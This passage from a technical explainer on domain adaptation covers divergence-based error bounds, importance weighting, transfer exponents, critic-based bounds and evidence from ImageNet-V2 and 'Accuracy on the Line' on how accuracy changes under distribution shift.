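| Blood value | Below 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood value and machine | Above 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.7 |

Every row assumes that training found a model with no errors on the source data. In the last row, the source data determine the cut-off for the old machine but not the weight on x₂, so the cut-off for the new machine could end up anywhere. Enlarging the class adds a good model but gives the developer no way to identify it.

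A developer with only unlabeled data cannot distinguish the first three rows. Estimating λ requires labeled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues note that a developer with enough of it would not need to adapt a source model.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

The divergence, unlike λ, needs no labels. Analysts can estimate it with a classifier that tells the two datasets apart, as for the baby scales, but the classifier has to come from the same class as the models whose errors we want to limit. If the lowest error rate in the class is err, the two samples are equally large, and the class contains the opposite of every model in it, then

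d_H = 2 · (1 − 2 · err).

A cut-off on the blood value cannot separate the two machines at all, although anyone who reads the machine number can.

For a guarantee, the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error. With m unlabeled inputs from each dataset, it is

4 · √( (2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign labels in every possible combination. For cut-offs on one blood value, d = 1, because no cut-off can flag the lower of two values and clear the higher. Even for this simple class, the allowance is 0.19 with 10,000 inputs from each dataset and δ = 0.05. For linear rules on 1,600 features, d = 1,601, and the allowance with 5,000 inputs is about 9.7, which makes the formula useless because the allowance is above 1.

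The estimate also tends to be too low, so it is a useful indicator of distance but can't guarantee that the bound holds. Finding the linear classifier with the lowest error is computationally intractable in general, so analysts train one in the ordinary way and accept a higher error, which lowers the estimated distance. They also usually estimate d_H, which is no larger than the d_HΔH in the bound.

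*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, presented an earlier version of the theory and tested this indicator. The task was to label the part of speech of each word in a set of biomedical abstracts, after training on 100 labeled sentences from *The Wall Street Journal*. The paper compared three ways of describing a word and its context: the original 3 million features, 200 random combinations of these, and 200 combinations chosen by a method that describes words by how often they occur with features common in both kinds of text.

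| Features | Loss on training data | Estimated divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Chosen combinations | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

A linear classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart about 95% of the time with the original features, but only about 55% of the time with either set of combinations. The random combinations still gave the worst results, because they had lost the information needed for the task along with the information about the source. A small divergence is therefore evidence of low target error only if the source error is also low. The original features did fairly well despite a divergence close to the maximum, as one might expect when the bound is loose.

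In their 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues experimented with Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and discarded the rest. They described each review by the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, and trained linear classifiers to predict whether it was positive. They used clothing as the target and each of the other departments in turn as the source. The greater the estimated divergence between a department's reviews and the clothing reviews, the higher the error on clothing.

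They took λ to be negligible, reasoning that one classifier, with positive weights on words of praise and negative weights on words of complaint, should work in every department. This is plausible, though a word like "unpredictable" may be praise for a novel and a complaint about a deep fryer. The experiment also had only four sources and one target. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, so the theory could rank the departments but not predict the error rates.

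### How the loss changes the distance

The theory so far covers classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the distance to any loss function L. Their discrepancy distance is

disc_L(P, Q) = max |E_P L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_Q L(h(x), h′(x))|, over all h and h′ in H.

The loss L(h(x), h′(x)) measures how far apart two models' predictions are. For classification with a loss of 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, the discrepancy is half of d_HΔH.

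The same data and models can give different distances under different losses. Suppose the models are the lines h(x) = wx with slope w between −1 and 1. In the source, x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In the target, x is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. No value of x occurs in both, so the total variation is 1.

The predictions of two lines with slopes w and w′ differ by |w − w′| · |x|. With squared loss, the discrepancy depends only on the average of x², which is 1 in both datasets, so the discrepancy is 0. With absolute loss, it depends on the average of |x|, which is 1 under the source and 0.5 under the target. Since two slopes can differ by up to 2, the discrepancy is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. If the true relation is y = 0.5x and a developer uses the line 0.3x, the mean squared error is 0.04 in both datasets, but the mean absolute error falls from 0.2 under the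 source to 0.1 under the target.

Mansour and colleagues derive the general form of this result. For linear models with several inputs and squared loss, the discrepancy depends only on the averages of the products xᵢxⱼ, so two datasets with the same averages have a discrepancy of 0, however else they differ. If the correct relation is the same in both datasets and is one of the models in the class, each model's risk differs between the datasets by at most the discrepancy. The straight line fitted to y = x² does not meet this condition, because no line is the correct relation.

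They also found a weakness in the bound with λ. Suppose there is no shift at all, and the best model in the class errs on 10% of cases. The bound for this model is 10% + 0 + λ, and λ is 10% + 10%, so the bound is 30% when the true error is 10%. Their alternative uses the best model for each dataset separately, h_P* and h_Q*:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h_Q*) + P(h ≠ h_P*) + disc(P, Q) + P(h_P* ≠ h_Q*).

In the case without shift, the new bound gives 10% + 0 + 0 + 0, which is exact. It is not always the lower of the two bounds, and R_Q(h_Q*) and h_Q* still depend on target labels.

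### What no learning method can guarantee

These bounds apply to an already trained model. A method that uses the unlabeled target inputs during training might not need one of the conditions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift. They proved that covariate shift combined with either one of the other two assumptions is not enough for any method that uses only labeled source data and unlabeled target data. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, by the bound with λ, even without covariate shift.

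A small divergence is not enough to guarantee a low error on the target. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and each model splits them at a cut-off. The source contains only the odd numbers and the target only the even ones. Two cut-offs disagree on a range of numbers, and any range contains nearly the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so half the divergence is at most 1/500. Every source example is labelled "healthy". The target examples may be all healthy or all ill, and covariate shift holds either way because no number occurs in both datasets. A learner receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same model. That model's target error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. λ is 0 if the target examples are healthy and about 1 if they are ill.

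Although no real disease alternates between odd and even numbers, the example shows how weak the covariate shift assumption is when inputs almost never repeat exactly, as with photographs or full medical records. Almost any labels for the new inputs are then consistent with the assumption. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under much stronger assumptions about how source and target are related, the amount of data a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of the settings they studied, most of that data can be unlabeled target inputs, which are often cheap to collect.

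A small λ is not enough, as the linear rules for the two machines show. Suppose that either all patients measured on the new machine are ill or none are. In both cases, some linear rule in x₁ and x₂ makes no errors on either machine, so λ is 0. Covariate shift also holds, because the machine number is part of the input. But the source labels do not determine which rule to choose, as with the model trained on adults and used on children.

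The positive result is less useful than it may sound, because the developer can estimate the divergence but has to take λ on trust.

### The bound and large neural networks

A larger hypothesis class can detect more differences between datasets. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, a network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images. If the hypothesis class contains such networks, half the divergence is at least 0.998, and the bound allows an error of practically 100%. The pneumonia networks still did clearly better than guessing on images from hospitals where they had not trained, so the bound was true but did not help predict their performance.

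Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, asked whether any of the later bounds do better. They listed 25 bounds and found that none of the papers proposing them had calculated the whole bound. Most of the bounds contain a term like λ, which nobody can estimate without target labels. Only three avoided such terms under the favourable assumptions of covariate shift and a source that covers all target inputs.

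Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four bounds for networks that read digits and X-rays. Three had no unknown terms and were taken or adapted from this list, while the fourth had an unknown term. All four bounds exceeded 1, even though the tasks were chosen to meet their assumptions. Much of the excess came from the allowance for sampling error, which is very large for a class as rich as neural networks and, in some bounds, is multiplied by the measure of shift.

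Breitholtz and Johansson reduced this allowance with PAC-Bayes, which bounds the error of a model chosen at random from those close to the trained one. The allowance grows with the distance between the trained weights and a reference point fixed beforehand. Random starting weights are a bad reference point because training moves far away from them. Instead, they trained briefly on part of the data, used the resulting weights as the reference point, and evaluated the bound on the rest. Some of the bounds then became tight. The best bound they could calculate from observed data weighted each source example by its density ratio, which is possible only if the source covers the target. That coverage is doubtful when a network can tell two hospitals apart almost perfectly.

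### One model at a time

The maximum in d_HΔH runs over all pairs of models, but a hospital wants to know about the one model it plans to use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore keep that model h fixed and vary only the other. They define the disagreement discrepancy between h and another model h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′).

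If y* is the rule that gives the correct labels, then R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + Δ(h, y*). This is an exact equation, because disagreeing with y* is the same as being wrong. Nobody knows y* on the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second model, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. They assume that the critic reaches at least as high a discrepancy as y* does. With n_P source and n_Q target examples, held back from training, it follows with probability at least 1 − δ that

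R_Q(h) ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic) + √( (n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_P · n_Q) ),

where the source error and Δ are the values measured on the samples. At δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 examples from each dataset. With only 68 target examples, as in some of their tests, it is about 19 points.

The bound depends on which critics are allowed. An unrestricted critic could agree with h on every source input and disagree with it on every target input, which would again give a bound of 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only critics that are linear functions of the network's features or of its final class scores.

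In the example of the two machines, suppose h has a cut-off of 0.5 and the critics are linear rules in x₁ and x₂. A critic can agree with h on the old machine and flag everyone on the new one, and so disagree with h on half of the target patients. No linear critic does better, so the bound is 50%, compared with 100% for the bound with d_HΔH. If the patients above 0.7 are ill, the true error is 20% and the bound holds. If the new machine reverses the labels, the true error is 100% and the bound fails. The assumption excludes cases like this, in which the correct labels are worse for the model than any simple rule.

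Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of images, including satellite and medical ones. The table covers networks that were not trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. The last row shows the most accurate of four existing methods that estimate the error without bounding it.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error | Share of cases where true error was no higher than predicted |
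|---|---|---|
| Critic uses all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic uses final scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic uses final scores, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Best existing estimate | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The critic's bound is less accurate on average, but it rarely underestimates the model's error, which matters more to someone deciding whether a model is safe to use. The critic has to be chosen empirically, and when Rosenfeld and Garg restricted it to too few features, the bounds started to fail. They also acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The theorem therefore replaces the question of how large the error is with the question of whether the correct rule is simple, and the evidence on that comes from benchmarks.

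They predicted that the bound could fail for networks trained to make the two datasets' features indistinguishable. Guessing "target" whenever a critic disagrees with h identifies the correct dataset in a share (1 + Δ)/2 of cases. Training that keeps the datasets from being told apart therefore also keeps Δ small, whatever the correct labels are. For these networks, the bound based on final scores held in only 75% of cases. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which matched features and a low source error still do not lead to a low target error.

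Training the critic is also hard because gradient descent cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly. Developers use smooth losses instead, but Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes the existing losses can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. The ideal critic disagrees with h wherever an input is more common in the target than in the source. But with ten classes and Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the trained critic will agree with h on inputs that are between 56% and 100% as common in the source as in the target. This happens because, when all ten scores are equal, the part of the loss that rewards agreement has a slope of 0.9, while the part that rewards disagreement has a slope of only 0.5.

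The critic then finds too little disagreement, and the bound comes out too low. Marchant and colleagues designed a different loss for disagreement and compared the two on 130 combinations of shift and model. Their loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. With either loss, the bounds still failed more often than they should when δ was small. The models included networks trained to make features indistinguishable, which may explain some of these failures.

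Rosenfeld and Garg's version assumes that one rule gives the correct labels in both datasets. *ODD* (2025) drops this assumption by adding λ back to the bound, and also accounts for where the two datasets overlap. When the same rule is correct in both, λ is 0 and the bound reduces to Rosenfeld and Garg's. Otherwise, λ depends on target labels that the developer does not have.

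## How much is old data worth for predictions about a new population?

When a shift changes only the mix of inputs, old labels remain valid for the new population. Old examples can then substitute for new ones, which may be expensive to label, but some old examples are more useful than others. The number of old examples needed to match the value of one labelled example from the new population depends on the direction of the shift and the learning method.

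### Why the direction matters

Suppose a model predicts from one measurement, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the source population and from 0 to 0.5 in the target population. A method that relies on nearby examples can use the half of the old data that lies in the target's range. If the source and target are swapped, half of the new cases lie between 0.5 and 1, where there are no old examples, and collecting more old data would not help with those cases.

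In both directions, the total variation distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.25. MMD and the H-divergence are also symmetric. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, point out that symmetric measures cannot reflect cases where learning from P helps with Q but not the reverse. The KL divergence depends on direction. KL(Q‖P) is 0.69 when the target has the narrower range and infinite when it has the wider one. But an infinite value understates the worth of the old data, which are still useful for half of the new cases.

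### Weighting the old examples

If every old example counts in proportion to its density ratio, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), averages over the old data become averages over the target:

Σ P(x) · w(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · f(x)

This is importance weighting. In the earlier example of a screening test, the share of young people falls from 80% to 20%, so a young person gets the weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and an old person 0.8/0.2 = 4. The test errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old. The weighted error on the source is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 20% = 17%, which is the error at the new clinic. The identity requires that the source can produce every input that the target can. (Under label shift, a ratio of label frequencies plays the same role.)

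Developers rarely know the ratio. They could estimate both densities and divide, but *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* notes that this tends to work poorly because densities are hard to estimate. It proposes estimating the ratio directly. Developers can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). Among older people in the example, 80% of the pooled inputs are new, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

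Weighting reduces the effective sample size. *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022) shows that if the ratio is at most b everywhere, n old examples are worth about n/b new ones in the worst case. For the two intervals, b is 2 when the target is the narrower one, so n old examples are worth about n/2 new ones, the same half as before. For the screening test, b is 4, so 10,000 old examples are worth at least about 2,500 new ones.

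A finer rule replaces b with V², the average squared weight under the source. For the screening test, V² is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so n/V² is 10,000/3.25 ≈ 3,080. V² is never larger than b and can be much smaller. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) gives an example where the source and target are bell curves with the same centre and variances of 0.9 and 1. Far from the centre the ratio exceeds any bound, so the rule n/b gives zero. But such inputs almost never occur, so V² is only about 1.006 and the loss is less than 1% of the data.

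Rare large weights are a problem when they apply to a sizeable part of the target. Suppose one in 1,000 old patients has diabetes, but half of the new ones do. Each old patient with diabetes then gets a weight of 500, and everyone else about 0.5. A sample of 1,000 old patients has a 37% chance of containing nobody with diabetes, and so no information about half of the target. If it contains three patients with diabetes, they make up three quarters of the total weight instead of half. V² is about 250, so the 1,000 old patients are worth about four new ones.

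Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Ma and colleagues cap them at √(nV²), so the cap rises with the amount of data. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that when very large ratios are rare enough, a cap removes a negligible part of the total weight.

Another remedy is to leave irrelevant information out of the ratio. For the two blood-testing machines described earlier, a ratio based on whole records does not exist, because no old record has the new machine's number, but a ratio based on the blood value alone is 1 for everyone. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a related result for learned features. If we also assume that the features keep everything in the input that is relevant to the label, weights based on them can give a lower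 target risk than weights based on the raw input, which add noise.

### When weights change the model

Weights matter in training if the model cannot fit the true relation everywhere. Take y = x² again, with old inputs from 0 to 1 and new ones from 0 to 0.5. The best straight line for the old data, x − 1/6, has a mean squared error of 1/180 on the new range. If examples below 0.5 get a weight of 2 and all others get 0, the best line becomes x/2 − 1/24, and its error is 1/2,880, one-sixteenth as large. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira proved that the density ratio gives the best weights for models of the wrong form when there are enough data.

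A parabola fits perfectly with or without weights because, as Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3*, the true parameters have the lowest risk under every mix of inputs whenever the model can express the true relation. Weighting can even do harm if the labels are noisy, because it discards examples above 0.5 that would still help to determine the parabola.

Large neural networks can usually fit all their training data, so giving some examples more weight than others may matter little. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images and reduced the weight of one class by factors of up to 256. Early in training, this strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared in plain networks. On a typical test image, 82% of the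 differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

The shape of the usual loss explains this. For an example that the network classifies correctly with margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256 ≈ 5.5:

256 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5))

Training keeps increasing the margins, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. Linear classifiers converge to the max-margin solution, which depends on where the examples lie but not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

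If the loss instead falls like 1/m as the margin m grows, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, and this effect doesn't fade at larger margins. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that weighted training with this kind of loss gave test accuracy similar to or better than weighted training with the usual loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) compared weighted and unweighted models trained on six images of digits. The distance between their normalised parameters settled at about 0.06 with the usual loss, but passed 0.22 and kept growing with the slower-falling loss.

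Weights can still be useful in deep learning. When Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers typically stop after three or four. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect, but the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count, which is hard to justify. Removing examples of one class, instead of giving them less weight, had a lasting effect.

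Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, so their evidence on covariate shift is indirect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that weighting made little difference to accuracy under covariate shift, but its datasets may not have suited the question. These results don't apply to weighting a test score, as in the 17% calculation, because the model is fixed by then.

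### Averaging nearby examples

Some methods predict by averaging the labels of old examples near the new input. Their accuracy depends on how many such examples there are, and the density ratio can be a poor measure of that number. Suppose old inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 3x², so that small values are rare, while new inputs are spread evenly over the same range. The ratio 1/(3x²) grows without bound near 0 and V² is infinite, so both rules give an effective sample size of zero, even though about 1,000 out of a million old examples lie below 0.1.

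Kpotufe and Martinet compare the probabilities of small neighbourhoods instead. Let B(x, r) be the set of inputs within a distance r of x, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(B(x, r))

for every r and practically every input x that the target can produce. In the example, the source gives the interval from 0 to r a probability of r³ and the target gives it r. The source's share shrinks faster by a factor of r², so γ is 2. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0, and γ is infinite if the source misses part of the target.

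The exponent γ also covers cases where no density ratio exists. Suppose patients in the old data vary in age, blood pressure and glucose, and all new patients are exactly 50 years old. Total variation is 1, because an exact age has probability zero in the source. But the old data include many patients close to 50, and γ is 1 if each group is spread evenly over the measurements that vary within it. If the two groups are swapped, γ is infinite, because patients aged exactly 50 provide no data on other ages.

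For classification, Kpotufe and Martinet derive an exchange rate. With one measurement spread evenly in the target, and a chance of illness that changes at a limited rate as the measurement changes, n old and m new examples together are worth about

n^(3/(3+γ)) + m

new examples, ignoring constants. With γ = 2, a million old examples are worth about 4,000 new ones. No method can guarantee more for every pair of distributions with this exponent, even if it knows both input distributions exactly, so more unlabeled data would not improve the guarantee. Kpotufe and Martinet also adapt a procedure for deciding which new labels to buy without knowing γ. It requests the label of a new input only if fewer than k of its 2k nearest neighbours already have one.

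### A measure that averages over the target

Pathak and colleagues studied the prediction of numbers and proposed a measure that depends on a distance h:

ρ_h(P, Q) = E_Q [ 1 / P(B(x, h)) ]

Of n old examples, about n · P(B(x, h)) lie within h of a new input x. So ρ_h/n is roughly the reciprocal of the number of old neighbours, averaged over new inputs. A larger ρ_h means a harder problem, even though Pathak and colleagues call it a similarity measure.

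Suppose the true relation f changes by at most L per unit of x (such a function is called Lipschitz), its largest absolute value is M, and the labels have noise of variance σ². A method that averages all labels within h then has a mean squared error under the target of at most a constant times

L²h² + (M² + σ²) · ρ_h(P, Q) / n.

The first term is the error from treating neighbours as identical. Their true values differ from f(x) by at most Lh, and the bound contains (Lh)². The part with σ² is the noise that remains after averaging, since the average of k noisy labels has a variance of σ²/k. The part with M² covers new inputs that have no old neighbours, for which the method predicts 0. A smaller h reduces the first term but leaves fewer neighbours, so the best h balances these two effects.

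For the source density 3x², ρ_h grows like 1/h² as h shrinks. Ignoring constants, the bound is h² + 1/(nh²), and with n = 1,000,000 the best h is about 0.03, for an error of about 0.001. Without shift, ρ_h would grow like 1/h and the error would be 0.0001. A bound based on the transfer exponent has 1/h³ in place of 1/h² and gives an error of 0.004. The transfer exponent describes the worst region, near 0, and this bound treats all inputs as if they were there. The bound based on ρ_h is lower because ρ_h averages over the new inputs, few of which are close to 0.

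The figure of 0.001 assumes the same h everywhere. A method could do better by averaging widely near 0 and narrowly elsewhere. The error near 0 would still be about 0.004, but only for the 6% of new cases below 0.063, which would add about 0.00025 to the average error. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) cites a rate of n^(−3/5) for sources of this shape, which gives the same figure.

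| Calculation for a million old examples | Mean squared error | Number of new examples with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| Density 3x², width adapted to each input | 0.00025 | 250,000 |
| Density 3x², bound from ρ | 0.001 | 32,000 |
| Density 3x², bound from the transfer exponent | 0.004 | 4,000 |

The last three rows describe the same old data and target, so a low value in the last column may reflect a fixed width or a loose bound. Such a value is not a good reason to discard old data.

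*Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (Trottner, 2023) extends the bound with ρ to data in which each example depends on the one before, such as successive words in a text. It also shows that a shift can make prediction easier. If the new inputs vary in fewer ways than the old ones, the error can shrink faster with more data than it would on the old population.

### Inputs without an upper limit

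Suppose a hospital predicts patients' satisfaction from their waiting times, which have no fixed maximum. The bounds above then break down. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, ρ_h is infinite even without a shift, because every further hour adds about the same amount to it. Zamolodtchikov's transfer function avoids this:

T(γ) = E_Q [ p(x)^(−γ) ]

Here p is the density of the old inputs. T(γ) is large if many new inputs lie where old ones are rare. Its most important feature is γ*, the value of γ above which T(γ) is infinite. With a single input variable and a Lipschitz relation between input and output, the error from n old examples shrinks like n^(−γ*) if γ* is below 2/3. Otherwise it shrinks like n^(−2/3), the same rate as for an evenly spread input without a shift.

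For exponential waiting times, γ* is the old average divided by the new one. If the average rises from one hour to two, γ* is 1/2, and a million old examples give an error of about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the average instead falls from two hours to one, γ* is 2 and the error is about 0.0001.

Old and new data together can do much better than either alone. For the rise from one hour to two, a million old examples alone and about 32,000 new ones alone each give an error of about 0.001. Combining them reduces the error to about 0.0003, whereas doubling either set would reduce it only to between 0.0006 and 0.0007. The new data cover very long waits, where the old data leave large errors because they include hardly any examples, while the old data provide far more examples at shorter waits. In this case, the combination beats the better of the two sets when there are between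 1,000 and a million new examples. Outside that range, the better set alone is about as good.

The theory assumes that the probability of a small neighbourhood is roughly proportional to the density at its centre. Exponential distributions and many with heavier tails meet this condition. Normal distributions fail it because their tails fall too steeply. The density 3x² also fails, because it is zero at x = 0 even though every neighbourhood of 0 has positive probability. Zamolodtchikov calls this condition arguably the most restrictive assumption in the theory.

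### Other methods, other exchange rates

Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimises

average squared error on the old data + λ‖f‖²,

where the kernel determines the norm ‖f‖, which is larger for rougher functions. Ma and colleagues prove that if the density ratio is at most B, this method needs no weights. With the right λ, its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can guarantee, and n old examples are again worth about n/B. The developer needs to know only B, not the ratio at each input. For many kernels, the best λ is smaller when B is larger, because the error from too much smoothing can be up to B times as large under the target.

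Under covariate shift, limiting a function's norm can do much worse than penalising it, although the two methods seem equivalent. Suppose the developer knows that the true function has a norm of at most 1 and chooses the best fit among all such functions. Without a shift, this works as well as using a penalty. Under covariate shift, Ma and colleagues construct cases in which its error is at least proportional to B³/n², while the error of kernel ridge regression, which uses a penalty, is about (B/n)^(2/3). With a million examples and B = 10,000, these are 1 and about 0.05, ignoring constants. In such cases, the best penalised fit has a norm well above 1, so the constraint rules it out.

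If the ratio has no upper bound but V² is finite, Ma and colleagues cap the weights, and n old examples are then worth about n/V² new ones. V² can be small even when the transfer exponent is infinite, as with the two bell curves, where V² is 1.006. It can also be infinite when the transfer exponent is finite. The density 3x² is an example, with a transfer exponent of 2.

With a straight line, old data can be useful even outside their own range. Suppose the true relation is a line with noisy labels, and return to the intervals at the start. A line fitted to n examples has an error, beyond the noise itself, of about

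(σ²/n) · (1 + D/S),

where S is the variance of the old inputs and D is the average squared distance of the new inputs from the old mean. With old data on [0, 1] and new cases on [0, 0.5], D equals S, and one old example is worth exactly one new one, not half. In the opposite direction, D/S is 7 instead of 1, so four old examples are worth one new one, although half of the new cases lie where there are no old data. But if the true relation is y = x², the line fitted on [0, 0.5] has an error of 0.042 on [0, 1], compared with 0.0056 for a line fitted there, and more old data will not reduce it.

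## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

Developers who choose between models by their test scores hope that both the scores and the ranking will hold on new data. In most image benchmarks, the scores fall but the ranking hardly changes. Researchers have also found cases where the ranking reverses, and some argue that the usual benchmarks are bad at revealing them.

### A second test set for ImageNet

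The makers of ImageNet collected candidate photographs for each kind of object from image searches and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to select those that showed the object. Researchers then tuned their models on the same test photographs for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure to find out whether this tuning had inflated the scores. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years and gave workers the original task, 48 photographs at a time. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. For each kind of object, Recht and colleagues drew ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

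The models typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the 10,000 new photographs, a collection now known as ImageNet-V2.

| Model | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, new test set | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 and 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 and 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 and 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 and 64 |
| Fisher vectors (no neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 and 65 |

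Luck cannot explain losses this large, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one point. Tuning on the old test set is an unlikely explanation too. It should have flattered the latest models most, so they should have lost the most. But each extra point on the original test set went with 1.11 extra points on the new one. (Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of tuning that inflates every model's score equally.)

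Accuracy depended heavily on the rule for choosing photographs. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all with correct labels. With the ten photographs of each object that workers selected most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower with ten photographs that at least 70% of workers selected, and 11.8 points lower with photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

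Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then found a fault in the matching, which they described in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Selection frequencies were noisy because only about ten workers judged each photograph. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a selection and the new candidates had not, so when nine out of ten workers selected a photograph, the result was more likely to be luck if the photograph was a new candidate. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

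Most of the drop therefore seems to come from photographs that people also find slightly harder to recognise, so the models look less fragile than the first result suggested. But a difference in the photographs that the collectors had tried to avoid still lowered accuracy by about eight points, which matters to anyone who relied on the original scores.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether this regularity also holds for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and drew a chart for each pair of source and target, with one point per model. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on held-out source data, and the vertical axis shows accuracy on target data. Both axes use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The scale turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into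 2, so a gain of one percentage point is a larger distance near 100% than near 50%. On this scale, the accuracies of the five models in the ImageNet table fell by similar amounts, between 0.31 and 0.36.

On many of the charts, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
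| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 (pretrained), 0.536 (not pretrained) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same with independent random noise | 0.44 |

The pretrained wildlife models had first learned from ImageNet. Both the satellite and the wildlife images belong to WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In its review of benchmarks, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that large performance gaps between familiar and new data persist on WILDS.

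Where the two accuracies closely followed a line, nearest-neighbour models and logistic regression fell on the same line as large neural networks. Training a model for longer or on more source data moved it along the line but not off it. The theory of Ben-David and colleagues does not predict this pattern. It gives a limit on how far the two accuracies can differ, whereas Miller and colleagues found that they could differ a lot and still be predictable from each other.

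Fitting the line, however, requires the target accuracies of several models, and measuring those requires labelled target data. Without such data, a developer can use the finding to choose between models but not to forecast an error rate. *ODP Bench* (2025) reports that methods for predicting accuracy from unlabelled data do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

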